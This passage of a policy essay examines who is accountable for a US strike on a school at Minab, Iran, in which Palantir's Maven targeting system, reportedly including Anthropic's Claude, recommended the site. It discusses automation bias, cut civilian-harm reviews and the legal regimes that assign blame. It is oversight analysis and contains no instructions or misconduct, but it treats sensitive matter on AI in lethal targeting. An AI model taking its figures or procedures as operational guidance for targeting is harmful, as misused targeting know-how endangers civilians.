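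In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

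Maven combines data from more than 150 sources into one picture for commanders. It also included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure doesn't show whether Claude helped recommend the school.

Officials said that staff used to need hours to draw up a list of proposed targets, and that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Staff could use the time saved to check the list. But Centcom was also preparing a very large number of targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but this isn't the time anyone had to review each target, because Centcom had planned strikes in advance.

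At least two further checks might have caught the mistake. One is target vetting, an optional procedure for testing the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it.

The other is a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map a target's surroundings and look for noncombatants. These reviews weren't required but had become routine. Hegseth had cut the specialists' teams by about 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Officials said no one on the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning.

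Assuming a 60-hour week for illustration, the one remaining specialist would have had 3.6 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Ten specialists sharing the work would have had 36 minutes for each. Nobody knows whether a longer look would have been enough, but a soccer pitch and play markings are the sort of thing these specialists look for.

### What Maven's users expected of it

According to the officials, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain where this expectation came from.

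A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the government's data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand the tools differently from how the contract describes them.

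If all of this is true, each side thought the other was responsible for checking the data, and the lack of a warning from Maven then misled its users. A target with no flag looks the same on the screen whether the software has found the record current or has never checked it. Users who expect a check will take the missing flag to mean that the record is current. This is a form of automation bias, and no contract clause would correct it unless the users knew about the clause.

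This is also why Palantir may be right in its position and still have something to explain. Some of its employees, including former senior officers, work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. If they knew what the staff expected and said nothing, Palantir missed a good chance to correct a dangerous mistake. If they did not know, the Centcom managers who trained the users bear more of the responsibility. Nothing published so far establishes whether they knew.

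After the strike, Palantir added the kind of check that users had expected. A person familiar with the work said that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for inconsistencies that people may have missed, and has already found some anomalies. The company could evidently build such a check within months, although this doesn't prove that anyone had asked for one earlier. Someone also needs to be responsible for the new check. Unless somebody measures how many out-of-date records it misses, users will again have to guess how far to trust a target when the check flags nothing.

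### Which human made the error?

According to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and that the likely cause was "human error", though he also said people should wait for the final investigation. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* that he believed a person had made the decision with help from AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also pointed to human decision-makers.

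They are probably right, but "human error" could refer to the people who reviewed the building and left the record unchanged, the staff who trusted Maven, the commander who approved the strike, or the leaders who set its pace. Saying that a human decided rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't establish which of these people are to blame.

According to Mother Jones' *Palantir’s co-founder thinks we should be less judgmental* (2026), Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale asked for more sympathy, telling investors that someone might have made 99 very good decisions before a single bad one. This may be a fair point about a tired analyst, but it is worrying when applied to a campaign, because one bad choice in a hundred would mean ten bad targets among the first day's thousand. Someone planning on that scale should have expected some bad targets. The officials also described an accumulation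 of smaller mistakes, which doesn't fit a story about one person's lapse.

Lonsdale added that Iran might have disguised the site to look like a target. The commercial images are evidence against this, since they show a school with a playground, and the officials said the school operated openly.

The American government has said much less. Some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to the officials, but the administration at first blamed Iran. In July President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By late September the government had not publicly accepted responsibility, and Banner and Backbone cites legal scholars who found in the autumn that it still hadn't.

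In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. The mission said that the US had failed in its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this went beyond negligence. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need to convict, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

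Iran's representative told the Security Council on 24 November that neither advanced technology nor private companies could shield a state from accountability, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). As a party to the war, Iran has an interest in making this argument, but the principle doesn't depend on who states it.

### Would it have happened without AI?

There is a good case that the strike was an ordinary intelligence failure. The record was wrong years before Maven processed it, and the analyst's note went missing because a database was badly connected. In Syria in the mid-2010s, the American military sometimes worked with target data that was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had declined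 during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

A similar mistake happened long before anyone used such tools. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others.

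The other argument is that AI let the military attack so fast that people stopped checking properly. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public explanation after grave harm to civilians. A pause on 1 March couldn't have saved the children in Minab, but it would have given the military time to look for other out-of-date records. Palantir's new check has found anomalies that suggest there were some.

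A little arithmetic shows how the two explanations fit together. Let *N* be the number of targets, *e* the share that are really civilian sites with out-of-date records, and *c* the share of those that checks catch. The expected number of wrongful strikes is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

| Campaign (all figures invented) | *N* | *e* | *c* | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, with good checks | 100 | 1% | 90% | 0.1 |
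| Fast, with good checks | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| Fast, with weak checks | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| Fast, with weak checks and a better database | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5 |

People who call Minab an ordinary failure focus on *e*, while people who blame speed focus on *N* and *c*. In the example, the same bad database causes fifty times as much damage in a fast campaign with weak checks as in a slow one with good checks. Repairing the database helps a great deal, but the fast campaign is still five times as dangerous as the slow one.

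It is harder to say whether more time would have saved this school. Several people had already reviewed the building, apparently without the time pressure of a war, and the record was still wrong. But they may not have been considering whether children would be inside during a strike.

AI could also have raised *c*. Sankar says that the tools make safety checks more consistent, and that work that once took 50 people two weeks now takes one person four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. A command could use the time saved to examine each target far more closely, or to attack many more targets with fewer staff. For Centcom, the administration, not Maven, set the pace, and Hegseth cut the teams. If speed removed the checks, those decisions need explaining at least as much as the software does.

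Evidence from earlier campaigns is thin. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. *Banner and Backbone* cites counts by the monitoring group Airwars of 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, but the military loosened its targeting rules in the same period, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the software.

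### Whom each position would hold to account

The rival views on accountability lead to different people, mostly because they pick out different decisions.

| Position | Who would have to answer | For which decision |
|---|---|---|
| A person should approve each action | The commander who approved the strike | Accepting the target without confirming its current use |
| People should set limits in advance | The leaders of Centcom and the Pentagon, and the administration | The pace, and which checks were optional |
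| Somebody chose the risk | Whoever approved the use of the target list | Relying on records known to be unreliable |
| Nobody can fairly be blamed | Perhaps nobody, for Maven's ranking of the site | None, if no one could have predicted it |
| The organisations should answer | The Defense Department, and possibly Palantir | Leaving the databases unconnected and the users' expectations uncorrected |

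Supporters of human approval for each action can say that it worked here because investigators can identify who approved the strike. The Pentagon knows who it was, even though the public doesn't. But a commander who approves hundreds of targets has to rely on what his staff and software tell him, much as the task force commander did when he approved the shot at the Iranian airliner in 1988. If Centcom skipped the optional vetting, whoever decided to skip it has more to explain than someone who approved a target after vetting wrongly confirmed it.

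On the view that people should set limits in advance, the most important decisions came days or years before the strike. Centcom could have refused to attack any building without a recent image and a current description of its use, or capped targets at the number its reviewers could examine. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, is the obvious person to ask whether it had such limits. Under the strict answerability that Baum and colleagues propose, he would owe an explanation even if he had never seen the Minab file and had done nothing blameworthy. Hegseth would owe one for the cuts to the civilian-harm teams. These questions would be worth asking even if the strike had never happened, and they can be answered without establishing exactly what Maven did.

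The argument that nobody could have known is weak here, because an analyst had seen the changes and people had given the software an incorrect record. A small responsibility gap might remain if nobody can reconstruct why Maven recommended the site for the first day, but that gap would not excuse anyone for failing to find out what the building was.

Leaders also can't easily claim they were unaware of the general risk, given the auditors' warning and the experience in Syria. They may never have had an estimate of how many records were out of date, but if so, they should explain why they didn't ask for one.

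Spreading the blame across organisations fits the officials' description of many small mistakes, but dividing the Defense Department's share by decision would be more useful. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the old target database and its late replacement, so its leaders could answer for the missing connection. The analyst who wrote the note in 2019 seems to deserve no blame, unless the job also included correcting the database. The staff who trusted Maven are the most likely to end up in the moral crumple zone. If the officials are right, these staff made a mistake, but their share of the blame depends heavily on what their superiors had told them the software would do.

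Strategic accountability belongs with Hegseth and Trump, who answer to Congress and the voters for how the US fights. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in October with questions about civilian deaths in Iran. Mark Esper, a Defense Secretary in Trump's first term, said the country should acknowledge and fix its mistakes. Voters elected a new Congress on 3 November without having seen the report. If the unnamed sources are right that Hegseth's advisers planned this timing, the advisers delayed the explanation until the voters, who were entitled to it, had lost their best chance to act on it.

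## What the law assigns to people, companies and states

Voters can punish a government for a strike like Minab without proving anything, but courts require proof. The families of the dead children could in principle bring claims against the United States, the officers involved or the companies that supplied the software, but they would have to prove something different against each. The patients whose records a thief copied from the clinic would also have to prove different things against different defendants.

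### States

International law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces and intelligence agencies as the state's own. The usual statement of the rules is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ to the state, and Article 7 does so even when an official disobeys orders. A claimant generally doesn't have to show that the state intended harm.

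The law still attributes an officer's conduct to the state when the officer fires on Maven's recommendation. A state that let software fire by itself could hardly argue that none of its organs had acted. Attribution is less simple for contractors, because Article 8 attributes their conduct to the state only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the obligation that matters most for Minab. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this duty as customary law, which binds both.

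A claimant would need to show that American forces fired the missiles, that a further check was feasible, and that nobody made it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that relying on data years out of date is hard to reconcile with Article 57 when the target is a fixed building and unclassified images show that its use has changed. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who doubts that military staff were unable to identify the school when journalists did so from open sources.

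AI makes this easier to prove in one way, because what is feasible depends partly on the tools available. A command whose software can compare thousands of records with recent images can't easily claim it had no time to check the records. Palantir's new check for stale intelligence strengthens this argument, though a court would have to judge by what Centcom could have done on 28 February.

AI also makes proof harder, because the state and its contractor hold the logs. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. It let Britain rely more heavily on inference because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. But when Britain refused to produce its own naval orders, citing secrecy, the court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. The ruling would help Iran argue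 from inference without Maven's logs, but it would also help the United States if it withheld them as secret.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that commanders must now verify the AI system as well as the target. This seems right, and the duty requires no new treaty, since commanders already have to judge whether their intelligence sources are reliable. It is less clear how much testing would be enough, and no court has decided that question.

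An honest mistake may be a defence. According to Just Security, the United States treats an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. The belief has to be reasonable, so the defence still depends on the checks made on the target.

States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces. Just Security bases this duty on customary law, the Pentagon's law of war manual and a standing instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and concludes that the law requires a public investigation. The rules it cites clearly require an investigation, but it is less clear that they require anyone to publish the result. Publication is the part of the Minab inquiry that has stalled.

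### Soldiers and commanders

If the officials' account of Minab is correct, one analyst had noticed the changes to the site, but no one who chose or approved the target knew that it was a school. The state is responsible for all of these people, so a claimant can combine one person's knowledge with another's failure to check. A prosecutor, however, has to prove what one defendant knew and intended, so a state can be responsible for a strike even when no individual is guilty.

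The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and Article 32 excludes criminal responsibility if a mistake of fact means the person lacked either. Just Security concludes that an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of the intent and knowledge required. The UN mission's finding in September concerned a different offence, an indiscriminate attack.

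The disagreement may be mainly about recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians can count as wilful. Most lawyers read Article 30 as requiring more than recklessness.

Large target lists make intent hard to judge. If a commander knows that each of his 1,000 targets has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of being a civilian site, and the errors are independent, the chance of attacking them all without hitting a civilian site is about 1 in 23,000. Article 30 counts a person as intending a consequence if he is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". It would be a stretch to say that he intends to attack a school when he doesn't know which target is a school. But it would be very hard for him to say that the risk hadn't occurred to him, because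 a measured error rate would prove that he knew of it.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. An ignored warning in a system's log might be enough to show that a commander should have known. Just Security describes the knowledge requirement as actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but that is the treaty's test for civilian superiors, and it is much harder to meet.

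But the lower standard doesn't help hold a commander liable for Minab, because Article 28 applies only if his subordinates committed a crime. If the targeting staff made an honest mistake, the commander isn't guilty under Article 28, however careless he was. The software can't be the guilty subordinate either, since Article 25 limits the ICC's jurisdiction to natural persons. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the matter.

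A court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors must prove that someone had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. According to Just Security, a prosecution is possible if investigators can tie the failure to update the data to one person.

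AI could make that harder if staff can say they thought the software was checking the data. An order naming the officer who must check each record would remove that excuse. Article 92 doesn't apply to the defense secretary, who is a civilian, and it probably doesn't apply to Palantir's employees at headquarters. Staff who trusted Maven could therefore be punished while those who set staffing levels are not.

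### Companies

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must usually prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused her loss. An American judge, Learned Hand, put the standard as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose the clinic's contractor could retest its filter for £20,000 a year, and this would cut the yearly chance of a £5 million breach from 3% to 2%. (These figures are invented too.) The test would save £50,000 a year on average, so skipping it looks negligent. If it cut the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, it would save £10,000, and skipping it would be reasonable.

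A measured miss rate makes *P* much easier to prove. That gives a badly run company a reason not to measure its miss rate, although a court can also find the company negligent for failing to do so.

Causation is harder to prove. In most civil cases the claimant must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Suppose the contractor promised that analysts would review every closed alert, but they didn't. In the phishing trial described earlier, analysts who saw the AI's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had cleared. A claimant would narrowly succeed on that figure. If analysts caught 45%, she might lose, and so might everyone in her position, even though proper review would have stopped nearly half of the attacks. Courts look at the evidence in each case as well as averages, and some compensate people for a lost chance. But the fewer attacks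 human reviewers catch, the harder it is to prove that the lack of review caused the loss.

The best-known ruling on whether a company is responsible for its AI system's output involved Air Canada's website chatbot. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but a page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

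In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said the airline was in effect calling its chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected that argument and held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

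Moffatt also had unusually good evidence, because he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A patient whose hospital's software closed an alert without notifying anyone would have no such record.

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive partly to deal with this kind of problem. The new version, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

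Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. These rules largely solve the problem that the manufacturer holds the logs a claimant needs, at least for harms that the directive covers.

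It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. A patient injured when security software shuts down her monitor could therefore claim, but the clinic couldn't, because only natural persons have this right. Patients whose records a thief copied but didn't destroy would get little from it, because a leak doesn't count as a loss of data.

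In the EU, those patients would do better under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people claim compensation for breaches of data protection law. In a December 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was appropriate. A clinic that never learned its filter's miss rate would find this difficult to prove. A justified fear that the data will be misused can count as damage.

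### Who pays under the contract

Contracts determine which company ends up bearing a loss. The supplier may promise a level of performance (a warranty), agree to cover its customer's losses (an indemnity), or limit what it will pay (a cap). Suppose the contractor charges £100,000 a year, its contract caps its liability at one year's fee, and the breach costs the clinic £2 million. The clinic bears the other £1.9 million, although the contractor chose the filter. The patients never signed the contract, so it doesn't reduce their claims against the clinic. Under Article 15 of the new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes injured people either.

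Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike, the supplier of the faulty security update of July 2024, which Delta said had cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims including gross negligence, which liability caps often don't cover. To avoid a cap this way, the customer must prove something much worse than an ordinary mistake, such as releasing an update without testing it.

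A contract can also settle who pays and still leave a job undone, as may have happened with the checking of Maven's data.

### Managers and security officers

The EU's NIS2 Directive makes management responsible for an organisation's cybersecurity. It covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health and energy, as well as firms that run security for others. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve and oversee security measures and to take training. Member states must ensure that these bodies can be held liable for breaches of the rules. In more serious cases, authorities can also seek to temporarily ban the chief executive of an organisation classed as "essential" from managing it. The maximum fine for an essential organisation must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

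A regulator has to prove that the measures weren't appropriate and proportionate under Article 21, which also covers supplier security. National law then determines a director's personal liability. Outsourcing the night shift doesn't end the board's duty. Directors have a defence if the minutes show that they approved an alert filter after discussing how many attacks it misses, but oversight will be difficult to show if the minutes record only a discussion of the price.

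NIS2 is weaker on attacks that nobody notices. Article 23 requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, but both periods start when the organisation becomes aware of a significant incident, so a filter that closes the alert for such an incident also delays the duty to report it.

Individual security officers have faced court more for what they told others about an attack than for failing to stop it. Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief in 2016, when hackers copied data on about 57 million people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it about Uber's security ten days before he heard of the 2016 breach. Uber did not tell the FTC about the new breach. It paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for honest researchers, and they signed agreements falsely stating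 that they had taken no data.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision, which means knowing of a felony and taking active steps to conceal it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. Silence alone isn't misprision, so prosecutors needed the payment and the false agreements to prove concealment. If an AI agent had drafted the agreements, Sullivan's instructions to it would have been further evidence of concealment.

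In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's software and used it to enter American government networks. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claim that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on accounting controls. The judge let the SEC pursue its claim about a security statement on the company's website, because it had plausibly alleged that the statement was false and that Brown knew of the security problems. The SEC dropped that claim in November 2025 and can't bring it again.

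The case therefore set no precedent at trial. The part that survived is still a warning to anyone who publishes a figure such as "99.9% accurate" for a filter that misses half of all attacks. Under the main fraud rule, the SEC would have to show that the statement was materially misleading and that whoever made it knew this or was reckless. An internal test showing the true miss rate would help considerably to prove both.

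### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closest to legally requiring the kind of reviewer that was hard to produce in earlier experiments. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. These organisations must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

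A regulator could enforce these duties without proving that anyone came to harm. Logs and training records would show whether a reviewer existed, but not whether she could catch errors. The regulator would need something like the planted attacks described earlier to test that, and the Act doesn't expressly require them.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed uses, such as policing and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

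Even then, they probably won't apply to most of the tools in a SOC. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A tool that watches employees for signs of theft might still qualify, because monitoring workers' behaviour is on the list, but the clinic's alert filter almost certainly wouldn't.

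Article 2(3) also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. So a police force that uses AI to identify suspects will have to meet Article 14, but an intelligence service that uses much the same software to rank warnings of an invasion won't.

### American rules on national security AI

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, set the previous policy. A framework published with it banned some uses of AI and required agencies to manage the risks of others. President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework. The civil-liberties group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National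 Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights.

Under NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads must answer for whether their organisations meet "these obligations". The obligations listed just before that phrase concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. The passage doesn't mention mistaken strikes or missed warnings. The memorandum separately requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but it doesn't name anyone who is accountable if they aren't. Its last section states that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

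It also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is reasonable for a country at war, but a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault may need permission to fix it. The official who can give that permission should therefore answer for any delay.

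The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). A general policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due by the same date. No updated directive seems to be public, so the 2023 version appears to still be in force. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

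American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Under the 2023 directive, someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then act by itself (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The directive also leaves out much of what matters for security operations and warning. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the earlier version exempted cyber weapons, and the 2023 version does too. The directive covers weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to people seems to fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the AI-enabled kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted that, the directive's tests and reviews could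 apply to a system like Maven.

The Pentagon also set out six "responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 memo. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported in October 2026 on how well ten AI projects followed them. The review's director points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that a memo isn't a department instruction. Officials on four projects said their requirements didn't align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten of more than 300 projects are too few for a reliable percentage, and some were at an early stage.

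The office that promotes the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out who does what.

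A Pentagon instruction on software development assigns responsibility much more clearly. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September developers have been fully accountable for code that AI writes for them. They must treat that code as unverified, a person must approve changes to security-critical functions, and the team must record which models it used. Under a similar rule for targeting, officers would have to treat every AI recommendation as unverified until a named officer had checked it.

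Homeland Security's AI rules cover its intelligence offices and are easier to waive. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of its AI directive, including the bans, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must consult others and document the reasons, so there is an identifiable official to question about a waiver. But a critic quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* objects that a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date.

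Congress may write stricter rules into the annual defence act. The draft that a Senate committee approved in June would require systems to keep records of how they selected targets and set up a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose a nuclear target.

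The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would require guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force. That description seems to fit Maven. Neither version had become law by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain.

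### Gaps left by secrecy and immunity

| Who answers | To whom | Rule | What must be proved | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | The injured state | State responsibility; Protocol I, Article 57 | Its forces skipped a feasible check | A court needs the state's consent |
| A service member | A court-martial | Military code, Article 92 | Negligent failure in a known duty | Civilian leaders are exempt |
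| A military commander | The ICC | Rome Statute, Article 28 | Subordinates' crime, which he should have known of | Honest mistakes aren't crimes |
| A software maker | Injured people | Product Liability Directive | Defect, damage and causation | Excludes businesses' losses and leaked data |
| A clinic or its contractor | Patients | Negligence; GDPR, Article 82 | Carelessness, or a breach of data protection law | An unnoticed attack prompts no claim |
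| A board | National regulators | NIS2, Article 20 | Inadequate security measures | Excludes national security bodies |
| A security officer | Prosecutors | Obstruction and misprision | Deliberate concealment | Doesn't cover ordinary mistakes |
| A user of high-risk AI | National regulators | AI Act, Article 26 | Inadequate oversight | Starts in December 2027; excludes defence |
| A US agency head | The president | NSPM-11 | Nothing in court | Nobody outside can enforce it |

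Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. Congress lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not for the combat activities of its armed forces in wartime. The court thought suits against the manufacturers would defeat the purpose of that exception. Palantir would presumably rely on the same reasoning, though its defense might be weaker if it had broken its contract.

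Iran did better as a state when it took the shootdown to the International Court of Justice in 1989. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families, without admitting legal responsibility. Iran had relied partly on a friendship treaty with the United States. The United States announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2018, so it's hard to see how Iran could bring a similar case over Minab. Iranian courts could rule for the families, but the United States would claim immunity, as Germany did successfully in 2012 when the International Court of Justice held that it was immune from lawsuits in Italian courts over wartime atrocities.

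Even when immunity doesn't block a lawsuit, secrecy can. Under the state secrets privilege, the American government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and judges sometimes dismiss cases that can't proceed without it. The privilege would probably cover details of how a classified system ranked a target or why it buried a warning. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the Pentagon follows its own rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies Directive 3000.09. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department couldn't comment on reviews of any particular weapon.

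Inspectors general and congressional committees can see classified records, so they are often the only people outside the chain of command who can question a commander or an intelligence chief about a particular decision. They can't do this effectively if the system kept no record of why it chose a target or dropped a report. The Senate's draft would require such records for targets, but published accounts of the draft mention no similar requirement for warnings that software ranks too low for anyone to read.

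## How an institution can assign responsibility before an incident

An institution can do much of the work of assigning responsibility before an incident by keeping a **decision register**, which lists each decision in its decision chain and the person responsible for it. A court does this work after the harm has happened, using whatever records survive.

No law described so far requires this exact document, but official guidance covers parts of it. National Law Review reports that NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the American standards institute, recommends that organisations assign a human owner for an AI system's actions and define who approves AI-assisted defence. NIST has since held a workshop to inform the next draft, so the wording may change.

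### What goes in the register

For each decision, the register lists who decides, who may override them, how long they have, what happens if nobody acts, what the record must contain and who reviews the result. It can list roles as long as a rota shows who fills each one at any given time, because an entry such as "the SOC" doesn't identify who should answer the phone at night.

The table needs a row for every step of the chain and for some decisions that institutions tend to leave out because they look like maintenance or public relations: where to set the detection threshold, which alerts software may close, who keeps the data current, and when to tell outsiders.

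### A hospital at 02:00

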